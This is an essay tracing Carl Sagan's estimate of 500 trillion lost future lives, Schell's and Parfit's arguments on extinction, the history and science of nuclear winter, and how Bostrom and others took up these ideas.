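# Carl Sagan's influence on existential-risk thought, from Parfit to Bostrom and Ord

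## 1982 to 1984: Schell, Sagan and Parfit on the loss of future generations

Carl Sagan (1934–1996) was an American astronomer at Cornell University who helped lead the Mariner, Viking and Voyager missions to the planets and wrote and broadcast about science for a mass audience. In 1983 he and four colleagues published TTAPS (named after their initials), a study of nuclear winter. This is the cold and darkness that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cause by blocking sunlight. Sagan argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be about a million times worse than one that killed hundreds of millions, because it would also prevent every later generation.

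Philosophers now discuss arguments of this kind under the heading of existential risk. *Extinction of the Human Species*, a 2025 review, adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is the plainest case, and the one people had in mind in the early 1980s. The journalist Jonathan Schell wrote about it in 1982, Sagan in the winter of 1983/84, and the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984.

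### Schell's second death

Schell published three long articles on nuclear war in *The New Yorker* in February 1982 and reprinted them that year as a book, *The Fate of the Earth*. He claimed that extinction involves two losses, which people tend to confuse. The first is the early death of everyone alive, and no catastrophe could be worse if we count only early deaths. The second is "the cancellation of all future generations of human beings", which he thought was in a sense the larger loss.

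He used two imagined disasters to separate the harm of mass death from the harm of extinction. In the first, a nuclear war kills most of the people on Earth, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and perhaps one day repopulate it. In the second, a substance sterilises every human being but does no other harm, so nobody's life is shortened, yet after a century or so there is nobody left. Anyone who finds the second disaster terrible has to admit that early deaths are only part of what makes extinction bad.

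Jeff McMahan reviewed the book in the *London Review of Books* on 1 July 1982, when the magazine listed him as a research student at St John's College, Cambridge. In the review, *The End of the Future*, he highlighted this distinction, noting that Schell thought both losses incalculably tragic but called the loss of future generations "supreme".

Schell then took his argument a step too far. He called the stake "humanly speaking, infinite", added that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", and concluded that we should treat a mere chance of extinction as morally the same as the certainty. He wanted to show that we have no right to gamble, but his reasoning also removes any reason to prefer a small gamble to a large one. It borrows from expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. If the loss is infinite, a 1%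 chance of it and a 90% chance of it have the same expected value, so a treaty that cut the risk from 90% to 1% would have achieved nothing.

### Sagan's 500 trillion lives

Sagan mentioned Schell's book in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his article in the Winter 1983/84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He named it and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as popular works that critics had labelled disreputable for taking extinction seriously. His passage on future generations comes some seventeen pages later, where he turns from the climate to policy, and does not mention Schell.

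Sagan wrote that if he had to put a number on the loss from extinction, he would include the people who would never be born. He was responding to an argument he had heard from some people, that the difference between a war that kills several hundred million and a war that kills everyone is "only a matter of one order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. That is correct if only the dead are counted, since five billion is ten times 500 million.

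To estimate how many, he assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a human species that lasts ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. He did not print the population figure, but his total implies about five billion. The sum then runs:

- 10 million years ÷ 100 years per life = 100,000 lifetimes, one after another
- 100,000 lifetimes × 5 billion people = 500 trillion lives
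- 500 trillion lives ÷ 500 million deaths = 1,000,000

Sagan's factor of one million is therefore his opponents' factor of ten multiplied by 100,000 generations. His inputs are open to dispute. A *New York Review of Books* review of *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the typical mammal species one million years, not ten million, which would cut Sagan's total to 50 trillion and his factor to 100,000. Sagan himself cited an estimate of 1.1 billion immediate deaths in a major nuclear war, and dividing by that gives a factor of roughly 450,000. Both results are still far above his opponents' "one order of magnitude", which would be correct only if the future lasted about a single lifetime.

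The lifespan is a more revealing input. Halving it from 100 years to 50 would double the number of future lives, though nobody would think this made humanity's future twice as valuable. A headcount is therefore a crude measure of value. It also treats a life that never starts as the same loss as a death. Sagan gave no argument for this assumption, and the factor of a million depends on it entirely.

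Sagan compared outcomes but not their probabilities. He conceded that no one could know that the worst would happen after a nuclear war, but thought it wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small". If probabilities are included, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 500 trillion lives is an expected loss of 500 billion, still a thousand times more than the certain deaths of 500 million people. Because Sagan's number is finite, halving the chance of extinction halves the expected loss, which avoids the problem with Schell's infinite loss. His estimate assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for ten million years, which later critics attacked.

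Alongside this number, Sagan listed other measures of what extinction would destroy, including human culture and scientific knowledge, the long record of evolution on Earth, and the meaning of our ancestors' lives, which had helped to make a future for their descendants. "Extinction is the undoing of the human enterprise," he wrote. He gave these measures only two sentences and assigned them no weights. The measure concerning ancestors differs in kind from the calculation because it is about people who had lived and what becomes of the things they worked for.

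### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit turned to the subject on the last two pages of the main text of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book about rationality, personal identity and our duties to future people. He asked the reader to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He supposed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is "very much greater".

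The percentages make the case as hard as possible for him. Nearly all of the killing falls in the first gap, and only one person in a hundred dies in the second. What Parfit set against this was time. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. (For 5,000 years of civilisation the fraction is about 0.4.)

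Parfit then named two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime, because it would prevent so much possible happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. This group would think extinction terrible because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. Parfit's favourite example was his own subject, non-religious ethics. Few people had worked on it before about 1960, so he thought it the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, with the most room to improve.

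Applying Sagan's figures to Parfit's cases, with a population of five billion, gives a first gap of about five billion deaths. The second gap is 50 million deaths and 500 trillion missing lives, about 100,000 times greater. Parfit did not make this calculation. His billion years and Sagan's constant population would together give 50 quadrillion lives, but the billion years measure how long the planet could house people, while Sagan's ten million are a guess at how long the species would last. Parfit's comparison also depends on the surviving 1% rebuilding civilisation, and he does not discuss whether they could. Sagan's comparison depends less on recovery, because his smaller wars leave most of humanity alive.

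Parfit had good reason not to count the future lives that would be lost. Measuring how bad that loss is requires a theory of how to value lives that may or may not happen, and he had spent four chapters looking for one. The obvious candidate is the total view, under which an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. Parfit showed that this view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called the theory that would avoid this and several related problems Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it. Sagan's calculation amounts to a rough form of the total view, with lives in place of well-being. Parfit appealed instead to a point on which people who accept such sums agree with people who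 do not.

That makes his argument the more careful of the two. It still leaves out people who reject a belief both of his groups share, that good things in the future count even if no one now alive, and no one who will live anyway, would be worse off without them.

### Do the unborn lose anything?

Many people disagree. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Someone who is never conceived is not deprived of anything. If this is right, Sagan's 500 trillion becomes zero and the factor of ten applies again.

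Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the family of theories on which an act is wrong if one could not justify it to the people it affects. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute this, and argue that her argument and a similar one by Johann Frick rest on the same assumption about merely possible people.

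Parfit gave his own reply in the same book. He imagined an energy policy that may cause a catastrophe several centuries from now. The policy would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so the eventual victims would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy is not worse for any of them, yet choosing it still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be open to moral objection even if nobody has a complaint, and he noted that T. M. Scanlon's contractualism would need revision for this reason.

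It gives Sagan less support, though, because one can care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, without thinking it would be better if there were more of them.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, states the objection more carefully. She is responding to a 2024 paper by McMahan, who thinks extinction is the worst practically possible outcome. McMahan starts from a case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, similar to Schell's sterilising substance, in which a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. McMahan judges that taking the pill makes things worse. Since the pill is better for every existing person, the explanation has to involve the people who could have had good lives but will never exist.

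Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter morally, and that a happy person who never comes to exist misses a benefit, but she denies that McMahan has shown that the missed benefit counts. Under what she calls the loss distinction thesis, a person's loss makes an outcome worse only if that person exists, at some time, in that outcome. A miserable child's loss can therefore make an outcome worse, but the benefit missed by a happy child who is never conceived cannot, because that child never exists in the outcome.

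McMahan has two arguments against this kind of asymmetry. The first is that if the misery a child would suffer is a reason against creating it, the happiness another child would enjoy should be a reason in favour. Roberts replies that her thesis explains why the two cases differ, and that McMahan cannot simply assume the thesis is false. In his second argument, we could populate a distant planet with a great many happy people and, inevitably, a much smaller number of miserable ones. If only the misery counts, we must leave the planet empty, and that seems wrong. Roberts answers that we may populate it because existence is a good gamble for each possible person considered individually, just as a parent may take a similar gamble on behalf of a child who already exists.

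In giving this second answer, Roberts accepts that the populated planet, with its miserable minority, is a worse world than the empty one, even though we may choose it. Any long human future will also contain some miserable lives. If we set aside the deaths of people already alive, her ranking seems to make that future worse than extinction, and to make protecting it permissible but not required. Many people will find that harder to accept than the claim that unborn people matter to some degree.

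McMahan's position also has a difficulty, which Roberts quotes him as conceding. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe, but if it is strong, we ought to have children far more often than most of us would accept. Sagan's numbers make the first half of this dilemma less serious. If an unborn life counts for a thousandth of a death, extinction is still a thousand times worse than his smaller war. The weight has to fall to about a millionth before the unborn matter no more than the 500 million dead. The most important question for Sagan's argument is therefore whether the weight is zero or merely small, and neither Roberts nor McMahan has settled it.

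A strict person-affecting view also rules out Parfit's ideal goods, unless their absence is worse for somebody. Sagan's point about ancestors might be compatible with this view, but only if the failure of what people worked for can be bad for them after they die.

### What survey respondents think

Parfit only guessed at what most people believe. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a variant of his question to 1,251 British adults, with a middle outcome that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. They divided the participants at random into five groups. Of the 257 people in the control group, who saw the plain version, 213 ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Only 23% of those 213 thought the difference between 80% and 100% dead was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead. The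 percentage would presumably have been even lower with Parfit's 99%, because the second difference would then include only 1% of the deaths instead of 20%.

The other four groups saw altered versions. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows what share of the participants who ranked the outcomes as expected found the second gap greater.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
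|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people (control) | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Prompt to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. The sterilisation result fits Schell's thinking, since he imagined his substance to exclude the deaths from consideration, but the difference between the American sterilisation and control groups fell just short of statistical significance. Respondents in the last row were told that the future would be wonderful. This was new information and described a better future than Sagan or Parfit assumed, so their answers do not show that the other respondents had overlooked something.

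*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of American and Chinese respondents called extinction within a century bad. Yet Americans ranked its prevention below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The researchers gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the reasoning by which Sagan's large number makes preventing extinction a high priority. The training made no difference to how they ranked extinction.

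### Whether either man influenced the other

Sagan and Parfit published on the same subject within months of each other and reached the same conclusion, so one may have read the other. According to The New York Review of Books, Schell and Sagan raised the point first, and professional philosophers, including Parfit, soon took it up.

In Sagan's case, the dates are evidence against this. Parfit signed his acknowledgements on 12 September 1983 and wrote that the text would go to the printer the next day. Sagan's article describes a Washington conference of 31 October and 1 November 1983 as already past, so he was probably still finishing it about seven weeks after Parfit's text was due at the printer. Parfit therefore cannot have used the published article, and Sagan cannot have used the published book, which came out in 1984.

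Both men circulated drafts, so either could have seen the other's work before publication. Sagan thanks several dozen people for discussion or for reviewing an earlier version, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller and the diplomat George Kennan, but not Parfit. Parfit thanks an even longer list of readers, almost all of them philosophers, and Sagan does not appear there, in the bibliography or in the index of names. Parfit does admit that a weak memory and poor notes had led him to present other people's ideas as his own, and he hoped that most of these forgotten sources were at least in the bibliography. There is no evidence of contact between the two, and they most likely reached their arguments separately.

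Schell is the only source that both Sagan and Parfit demonstrably knew of. Sagan names Schell's book, and Parfit's bibliography lists the 1982 paperback. The index of *Reasons and Persons* gives only that bibliography page for Schell, so Parfit never discusses him by name, and the entry is not enough to establish that Parfit's three outcomes came from Schell's two disasters. But the resemblance is close, because both Schell and Parfit contrast a war that leaves a few survivors with human extinction.

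Schell's ideas could certainly have reached Parfit through McMahan, who had set out Schell's two losses in print in July 1982 and helped Parfit compile the bibliography. Parfit also thanks him repeatedly for his help with the chapters on future generations. But in October 1981, before Schell's articles appeared, McMahan was already asking in *Problems of Population Theory* what moral reasons there might be to secure the indefinite survival of the human race. Parfit's bibliography also lists McMahan's then-forthcoming essay *Nuclear deterrence and future generations* (1986), in which McMahan argued that it matters considerably more that future generations exist than that they escape Soviet rule. Parfit himself credits Sidgwick, who died in 1900, with the thought that extinction would be the worst of crimes.

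## 1983 to 2026: the nuclear-winter campaign and how its science held up

Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future lives matters for policy only if a nuclear war could kill everyone. The estimates he cited put immediate deaths at 1.1 billion at most, far short of extinction. Most of his *Foreign Affairs* article is therefore about a climate mechanism that he and his colleagues had arrived at through their work on Mars.

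As Sagan told it in *Nuclear Winter* (1983), the Mariner 9 probe reached Mars in late 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the air and left the ground unusually cold. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and their results came close to the measured cooling. In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke would come from burning cities and forests. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) note in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that Crutzen and Birks did not work out the smoke's effect on temperatures. TTAPS took up that question.

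### The campaign of 1983 and 1984

The TTAPS team first presented its results to almost 100 other scientists at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983. A group of 40 biologists also met that month to assess the biological consequences, and concluded that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded".

The publicity began on Sunday 30 October, when Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. A two-day conference in Washington opened the next day. In November Sagan joined a televised discussion after *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack. His warning reached tens of millions of viewers, according to the historian William Knoblauch (2014). Sagan also hired a public relations firm and toured college campuses. His *Foreign Affairs* article came out that winter, and *Science* published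 TTAPS on 23 December, together with the biologists' paper. In 1984 Sagan testified before Congress, as did Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who became his main opponent.

Sagan was more the group's spokesman than its modeller. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* cites David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors and did not consider Sagan a major scientific contributor to the paper. Three of the others worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared angering the Reagan administration. Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

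### What TTAPS calculated

Nuclear winter would start with fires. A warhead that explodes above a city ignites buildings, fuel and plastics, which give off black, oily smoke. Separate fires may merge into a firestorm, in which winds blow inwards from every side and feed a rising column of hot air. That column can lift soot to the top of the troposphere, the layer where weather occurs, or into the stratosphere above it. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low, but soot in the stratosphere can remain for years. There it absorbs sunlight, which warms the upper air but leaves the ground darker and colder, so crops fail. Explosions at ground level, such as attacks on missile silos, add fine dust with a similar effect.

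The baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons in 10,400 explosions, with 20% of the explosive power aimed at urban or industrial targets. Sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. Land temperatures away from the coasts dropped to −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Sagan listed the fuel assumptions in a note to his *Foreign Affairs* article. In the inner cities, 12,000 square kilometres burn, with 10 grams of material on each square centimetre, and 1.1% of it rises as smoke. In the suburbs, 230,000 square kilometres burn, with 1.5 grams per square centimetre, and 3.6% rises. These figures give about 137 million tonnes of smoke, nine-tenths of it from the suburbs.

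A second case caused more surprise. In it, 1,000 small warheads totalling 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, burned the centres of 100 cities. Sagan reported cold and darkness almost as severe as in the baseline. One reason is that every warhead hit a city. Another, given in the same note, is that the team assumed 3.3% of the burned material rose as smoke, three times the inner-city figure in the baseline. The claim that a small war could cause nuclear winter depended heavily on that smoke assumption.

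The model was also one-dimensional. It included the movement of particles up and down a single column of air but not their spread across latitude and longitude. Sagan explained this in *Foreign Affairs* and wrote that a three-dimensional calculation would be helpful. Preliminary estimates suggested that winds would reduce the cooling by some 30%, from about 40 °C to about 30 °C, but he left the correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out two effects that might have made the cold last longer.

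Sagan had opened the same article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about lesser matters. A one-dimensional model does not obviously meet that standard, although he could point to half a dozen confirming calculations, some of them Soviet. In *Parade* he argued almost the reverse, that scientific caution is of doubtful use when billions of lives are at stake. The two positions are compatible if the first is about what a scientist may assert and the second is about what a government should guard against. But Sagan, according to Smithsonian magazine, tended to stress the most extreme predictions in public, and this made the distinction hard to see.

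*Parade* published the conclusion almost eight weeks before the calculation appeared in print, so scientists outside the spring review could not yet check it. Critics objected that Sagan was using his fame to press a policy before his peers could judge the evidence. The work had been reviewed, since *Science* had accepted the paper and the Cambridge meeting was far larger than any panel of referees. But the *Parade* article was misleading on an important point. Sagan did not tell readers that the model was one-dimensional, and he wrote that the team's tasks included working out how the particles "spread in longitude and latitude".

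### The climatic threshold

In the TTAPS calculations, smoke had only minor effects below about 100 million tonnes in the troposphere, but the damage grew quickly above that level. Sagan converted this into a rough climatic threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together then had about 18,000 strategic warheads and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds. Sagan called for a cut of more than 90%, beyond the 84% that the diplomat George Kennan had proposed in 1981. A 90% cut in strategic warheads would leave 1,800, still near the top of Sagan's range.

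The threshold gave disarmament a target. If arsenals were cut below it, no computer fault or mad leader could cause a nuclear winter, because too few weapons would remain. A large first strike from an arsenal above the threshold would be suicidal even without retaliation, since the smoke would reach the attacker's own farmland.

It also suggested some bad ideas, several of which Sagan raised himself. A government might plan a war that stayed just below the threshold, or build small burrowing warheads that start few fires and so make a first strike more tempting. A minor power might acquire 500 warheads to be taken seriously. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) raised the worry again, asking whether studying wars below the threshold makes nuclear weapons more likely to be used, and whether such wars are possible given the risk of escalation.

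### Thompson and Schneider, and the Kuwait fires

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, in the summer 1986 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In their model, winds now moved the smoke, rain removed some of it, and the oceans kept the land warmer. Summer cooling over land in the northern mid-latitudes averaged roughly 10 to 15 °C. Sagan had expected the extra dimensions to reduce his estimate of 40 °C of cooling by about 30%, but they reduced it by about two-thirds.

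Thompson and Schneider gave the global apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". They saw no real potential for human extinction and no plausible threshold. These findings challenged the weakest parts of Sagan's argument, since he relied on the possibility of extinction for his factor of a million and on the threshold to justify a 90% cut.

People began to talk of a "nuclear autumn", a phrase the journalist Andrew Revkin recalled in an interview with The World (2016). The phrase makes the result sound milder than it was. Sagan had cited an estimate that cooling of 12 to 15 °C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States, and the new figures overlapped with that range. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, similarly concludes that the large studies governments and international bodies funded after TTAPS moderated the most extreme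 forecasts but still found that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically.

Sagan's next forecast hurt his case more. In January 1991, as war over Kuwait began, he warned that smoke from burning oil wells could rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of Asia. He compared the likely effect to that of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which cooled the world by about 1 °C and led to the "year without a summer". The physicist Fred Singer predicted on the television programme *Nightline* that the smoke would stay low and wash out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews put out the last of them in November. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and lowered temperatures around the Persian Gulf by 4 to 6 °C. But very little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not disrupt Asia's harvests. Sagan admitted the error in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

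Scattered oil fires in a desert are a poor model for a city firestorm, so the Kuwait fires did not refute nuclear winter. They did show that Sagan had overestimated how easily smoke rises, which matters because the theory depends on smoke rising.

### The science since 2007

Nuclear-winter research nearly stopped after the Cold War but revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. Robock, Xia and Mian give the current estimates in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (2026). Five million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year, and relatively small nuclear wars could threaten 1 to 2 billion people with famine. A war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot there would starve about 6 billion.

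That last figure assumes that international trade stops and that each country fully feeds as many people as it can while the rest starve. It leaves out fallout and the loss of fertiliser, fuel and transport, which would make matters worse. Even so, roughly 2 billion people would survive the famine, so the estimate is closer to Parfit's second outcome than to his third. The effects also scale with the amount of soot, so a safe threshold is unlikely.

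All these numbers assume that the soot is already in the stratosphere. How much would get there is still in dispute, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, does not resolve it. The committee set out four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one, but it ran no models and gave no outcomes for the scenarios. It judged the uncertainties to be greatest for fires and their emissions, and for human behaviour afterwards. Nobody knows with much confidence how much material in a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, or how much of the soot would rain out. The committee recommended that research groups run their models on common scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

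According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there. His description is more accurate than that of Robock and colleagues, who present the study as an echo of the 1980s findings. Ross adds that university scientists mostly find severe effects, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories are more doubtful, and a Los Alamos study of a regional war found negligible effects. He suspects the laboratories of an institutional interest, but Robock and his co-authors argue for disarmament in the same article as their estimates, so motives can't settle which side is right.

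Direct evidence is scarce, and the newest comes from the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. Starr (2026), in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*, describes how David Romps and colleagues used an entry by the navigator, who wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 750 kilometres away. A military memorandum recorded that haze, not the curvature of the Earth, had ended the crew's view, so the top of the smoke must still have been above the horizon. After allowing for the bending of light in the atmosphere, Romps and colleagues calculated with 95% confidence that the smoke had risen at least 11.3 kilometres. That is in the upper troposphere, and much higher than the Kuwaiti smoke generally went, but it does not establish that soot reached the stratosphere.

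In an earlier paper, *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022), Tarshish and Romps argue that a plume needs the heat released by condensing water vapour to get that high, so the same fire might do much more harm in humid air than in dry. The historical temperature record does not settle the question either way. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for cooling after American air raids burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities in 1945, but could not formally detect any. The measurements are poor, and in the TTAPS baseline 26 times that area burned in inner cities alone.

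Sagan thought the number of strategic warheads was the best simple index of climatic danger, but recent modelling gives more weight to location. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues find in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (2026) that a small war in the tropics could destroy more ozone than a large one farther north. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is reviewing the whole subject, the first such UN study since 1988, and will report in 2027. Toon, the TTAPS author still most active in the field, remains cautious about death totals. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of his October 2026 lecture, describes deaths from blast as relatively easy to compute and deaths from environmental change as difficult to predict.

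### Did the campaign change policy?

In a recording from 11 February 1985 that Retro Report uses, Reagan mentions nuclear winter by name and says reputable scientists were warning that nuclear war would have no victor, because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". His officials saw no reason to change course. In a 1985 report that Congress had ordered, and that Scouras and colleagues quote, the Defense Department agreed that nuclear war must be prevented but warned against relaxing deterrence in the hope that fear of the climate effects would restrain Moscow. According to the historian Lawrence Badash, the administration used nuclear winter to argue for deterrence and even for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield.

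The evidence is better on the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". According to Smithsonian magazine, he also told Reagan at a 1988 meeting that Sagan had been an important influence. Both remarks came after the December 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, and politicians' later accounts of their own motives are weak evidence. But the remarks at least show that the argument reached him and that he thought it worth repeating.

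Robock and colleagues go further, writing that the findings helped lead Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race and to declare jointly at the 1985 Geneva summit that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan had already used almost exactly those words in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before the *Parade* article.

Historians partly disagree about how much influence nuclear winter had. Badash concluded that it was plausible science that did little to shape policy. Paul Rubinson, whose 2014 article Knoblauch reviews, agrees that Congress largely ignored it but thinks that some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. He also found that Soviet dissidents took it up. Vladimir Brodsky's Moscow Trust Group publicised nuclear winter when the authorities would not, and the state put Brodsky on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson counts nuclear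 winter as one of several causes of the Cold War's end, alongside human rights, glasnost and mutually assured destruction. The failing Soviet economy also gave Gorbachev a strong reason to spend less on weapons. In a master's thesis on the opinion polls of the time, Powell argues that unemployment and the state of the economy shaped how the American public received the warnings.

The size of the cuts also suggests that nuclear winter did not drive them, since neither government aimed for Sagan's threshold. The world still has roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, about three-quarters fewer than the two superpowers held in 1983 but several times the upper end of his range. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. The campaign may well have strengthened Gorbachev's case for cuts he wanted for other reasons, but there is little sign that it determined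 their size.

### The cost to Sagan

Sagan called nuclear winter perhaps the most controversial scientific debate he had been involved in. Some of the hostility was political. Teller called him a "propagandizer", and in 1984 a few physicists and astronomers who supported the missile shield founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which later attacked climate science with tactics from the nuclear-winter debate. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel, who had no stake in the shield, wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that nuclear-winter research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Many scientists disliked seeing a colleague on television so often.

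Two biographies of Sagan treat the campaign as an embarrassing lapse in an otherwise admirable career, but Rubinson disagrees. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting Sagan. It is hard to tell how much nuclear winter was to blame, because some of his opponents thought his research too slight and others resented his fame. Two years later the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal.

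## 1994 to 2026: Sagan's ideas in the work of Bostrom, Ord and their critics

In 1994 Sagan published *Pale Blue Dot*, a book about the human future in space. In one passage he imagined a history that many planets might share. Life begins, intelligence evolves, and a species discovers that nature follows laws, which it can use to save or take lives on an enormous scale. Almost at once it gains the power to alter its whole world. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive what Sagan called the time of perils, while others, less lucky or less prudent, die out.

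The time of perils is a period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to avoid doing so. The idea fills a gap in Sagan's earlier calculation, which did not explain how humanity would survive everything else it might invent in ten million years. If the danger is temporary, a civilisation that survives it could have a very long future. But Sagan said only that this "might be" a familiar progression, and he knew of just one planet where it had begun.

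### Who cites Sagan

Nick Bostrom gave the study of existential risk its name. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* cites neither Sagan nor Parfit among its 104 references, and mentions nuclear winter only once, in brackets and without a source. On Cold War fears, it draws on Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, a grim remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, and two works of fiction, including *On the Beach*, which Sagan had also mentioned. The predecessor Bostrom praises is the philosopher John Leslie, author of *The End of the World* (1996). The main text of Bostrom's 2003 article on what is lost by delaying space settlement mentions neither Sagan nor Parfit.

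Ten years later, Bostrom gave Parfit a central place. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he quotes Parfit's three outcomes at length to explain why an existential catastrophe would be so bad, and he thanks Parfit for comments. The reference list does not include Sagan.

Some of Bostrom's colleagues knew Sagan's passage. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Matheny argued that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could have a high expected value, because it would save all future lives, and he estimated the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth against asteroids. In 2008 he, Anders Sandberg and Milan Ćirković wrote an article, available from the think tank IEET, that quotes Sagan's figure of 500 trillion. Bostrom thanks all three in his 2013 paper. He may well have come across Sagan's figure through them, but he built on Parfit's work instead.

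In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) includes Sagan in a list of people who have made the argument. The list starts with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in 1979, followed by Sagan in 1983 and Parfit in 1984, and goes on to Bostrom and Matheny. It is evidence of who published first, but does not show who learned from whom.

### Bostrom's larger numbers

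For his lowest estimate of what extinction would cost, Bostrom takes Parfit's billion years of habitable Earth and assumes that the planet could sustain at least a billion people. His total implies lives of about 100 years, the same figure Sagan used:

- 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10 million lifetimes, one after another
- 10 million lifetimes × 1 billion people = 10<sup>16</sup> lives, or 10 quadrillion
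- one millionth of one percentage point = 1 in 100 million
- 10<sup>16</sup> lives ÷ 100 million = 100 million lives

Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore be worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom's total is 20 times Sagan's because he assumes a fifth of Sagan's population for a hundred times as long. With Sagan's 500 trillion, the same reduction would be worth five million lives.

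Bostrom then considers minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe, which gives him 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup> lives. His inputs actually give 10<sup>30</sup>, which is ten billion times more. Correcting the error would not change his conclusion, so it makes more sense to examine his assumptions than his arithmetic.

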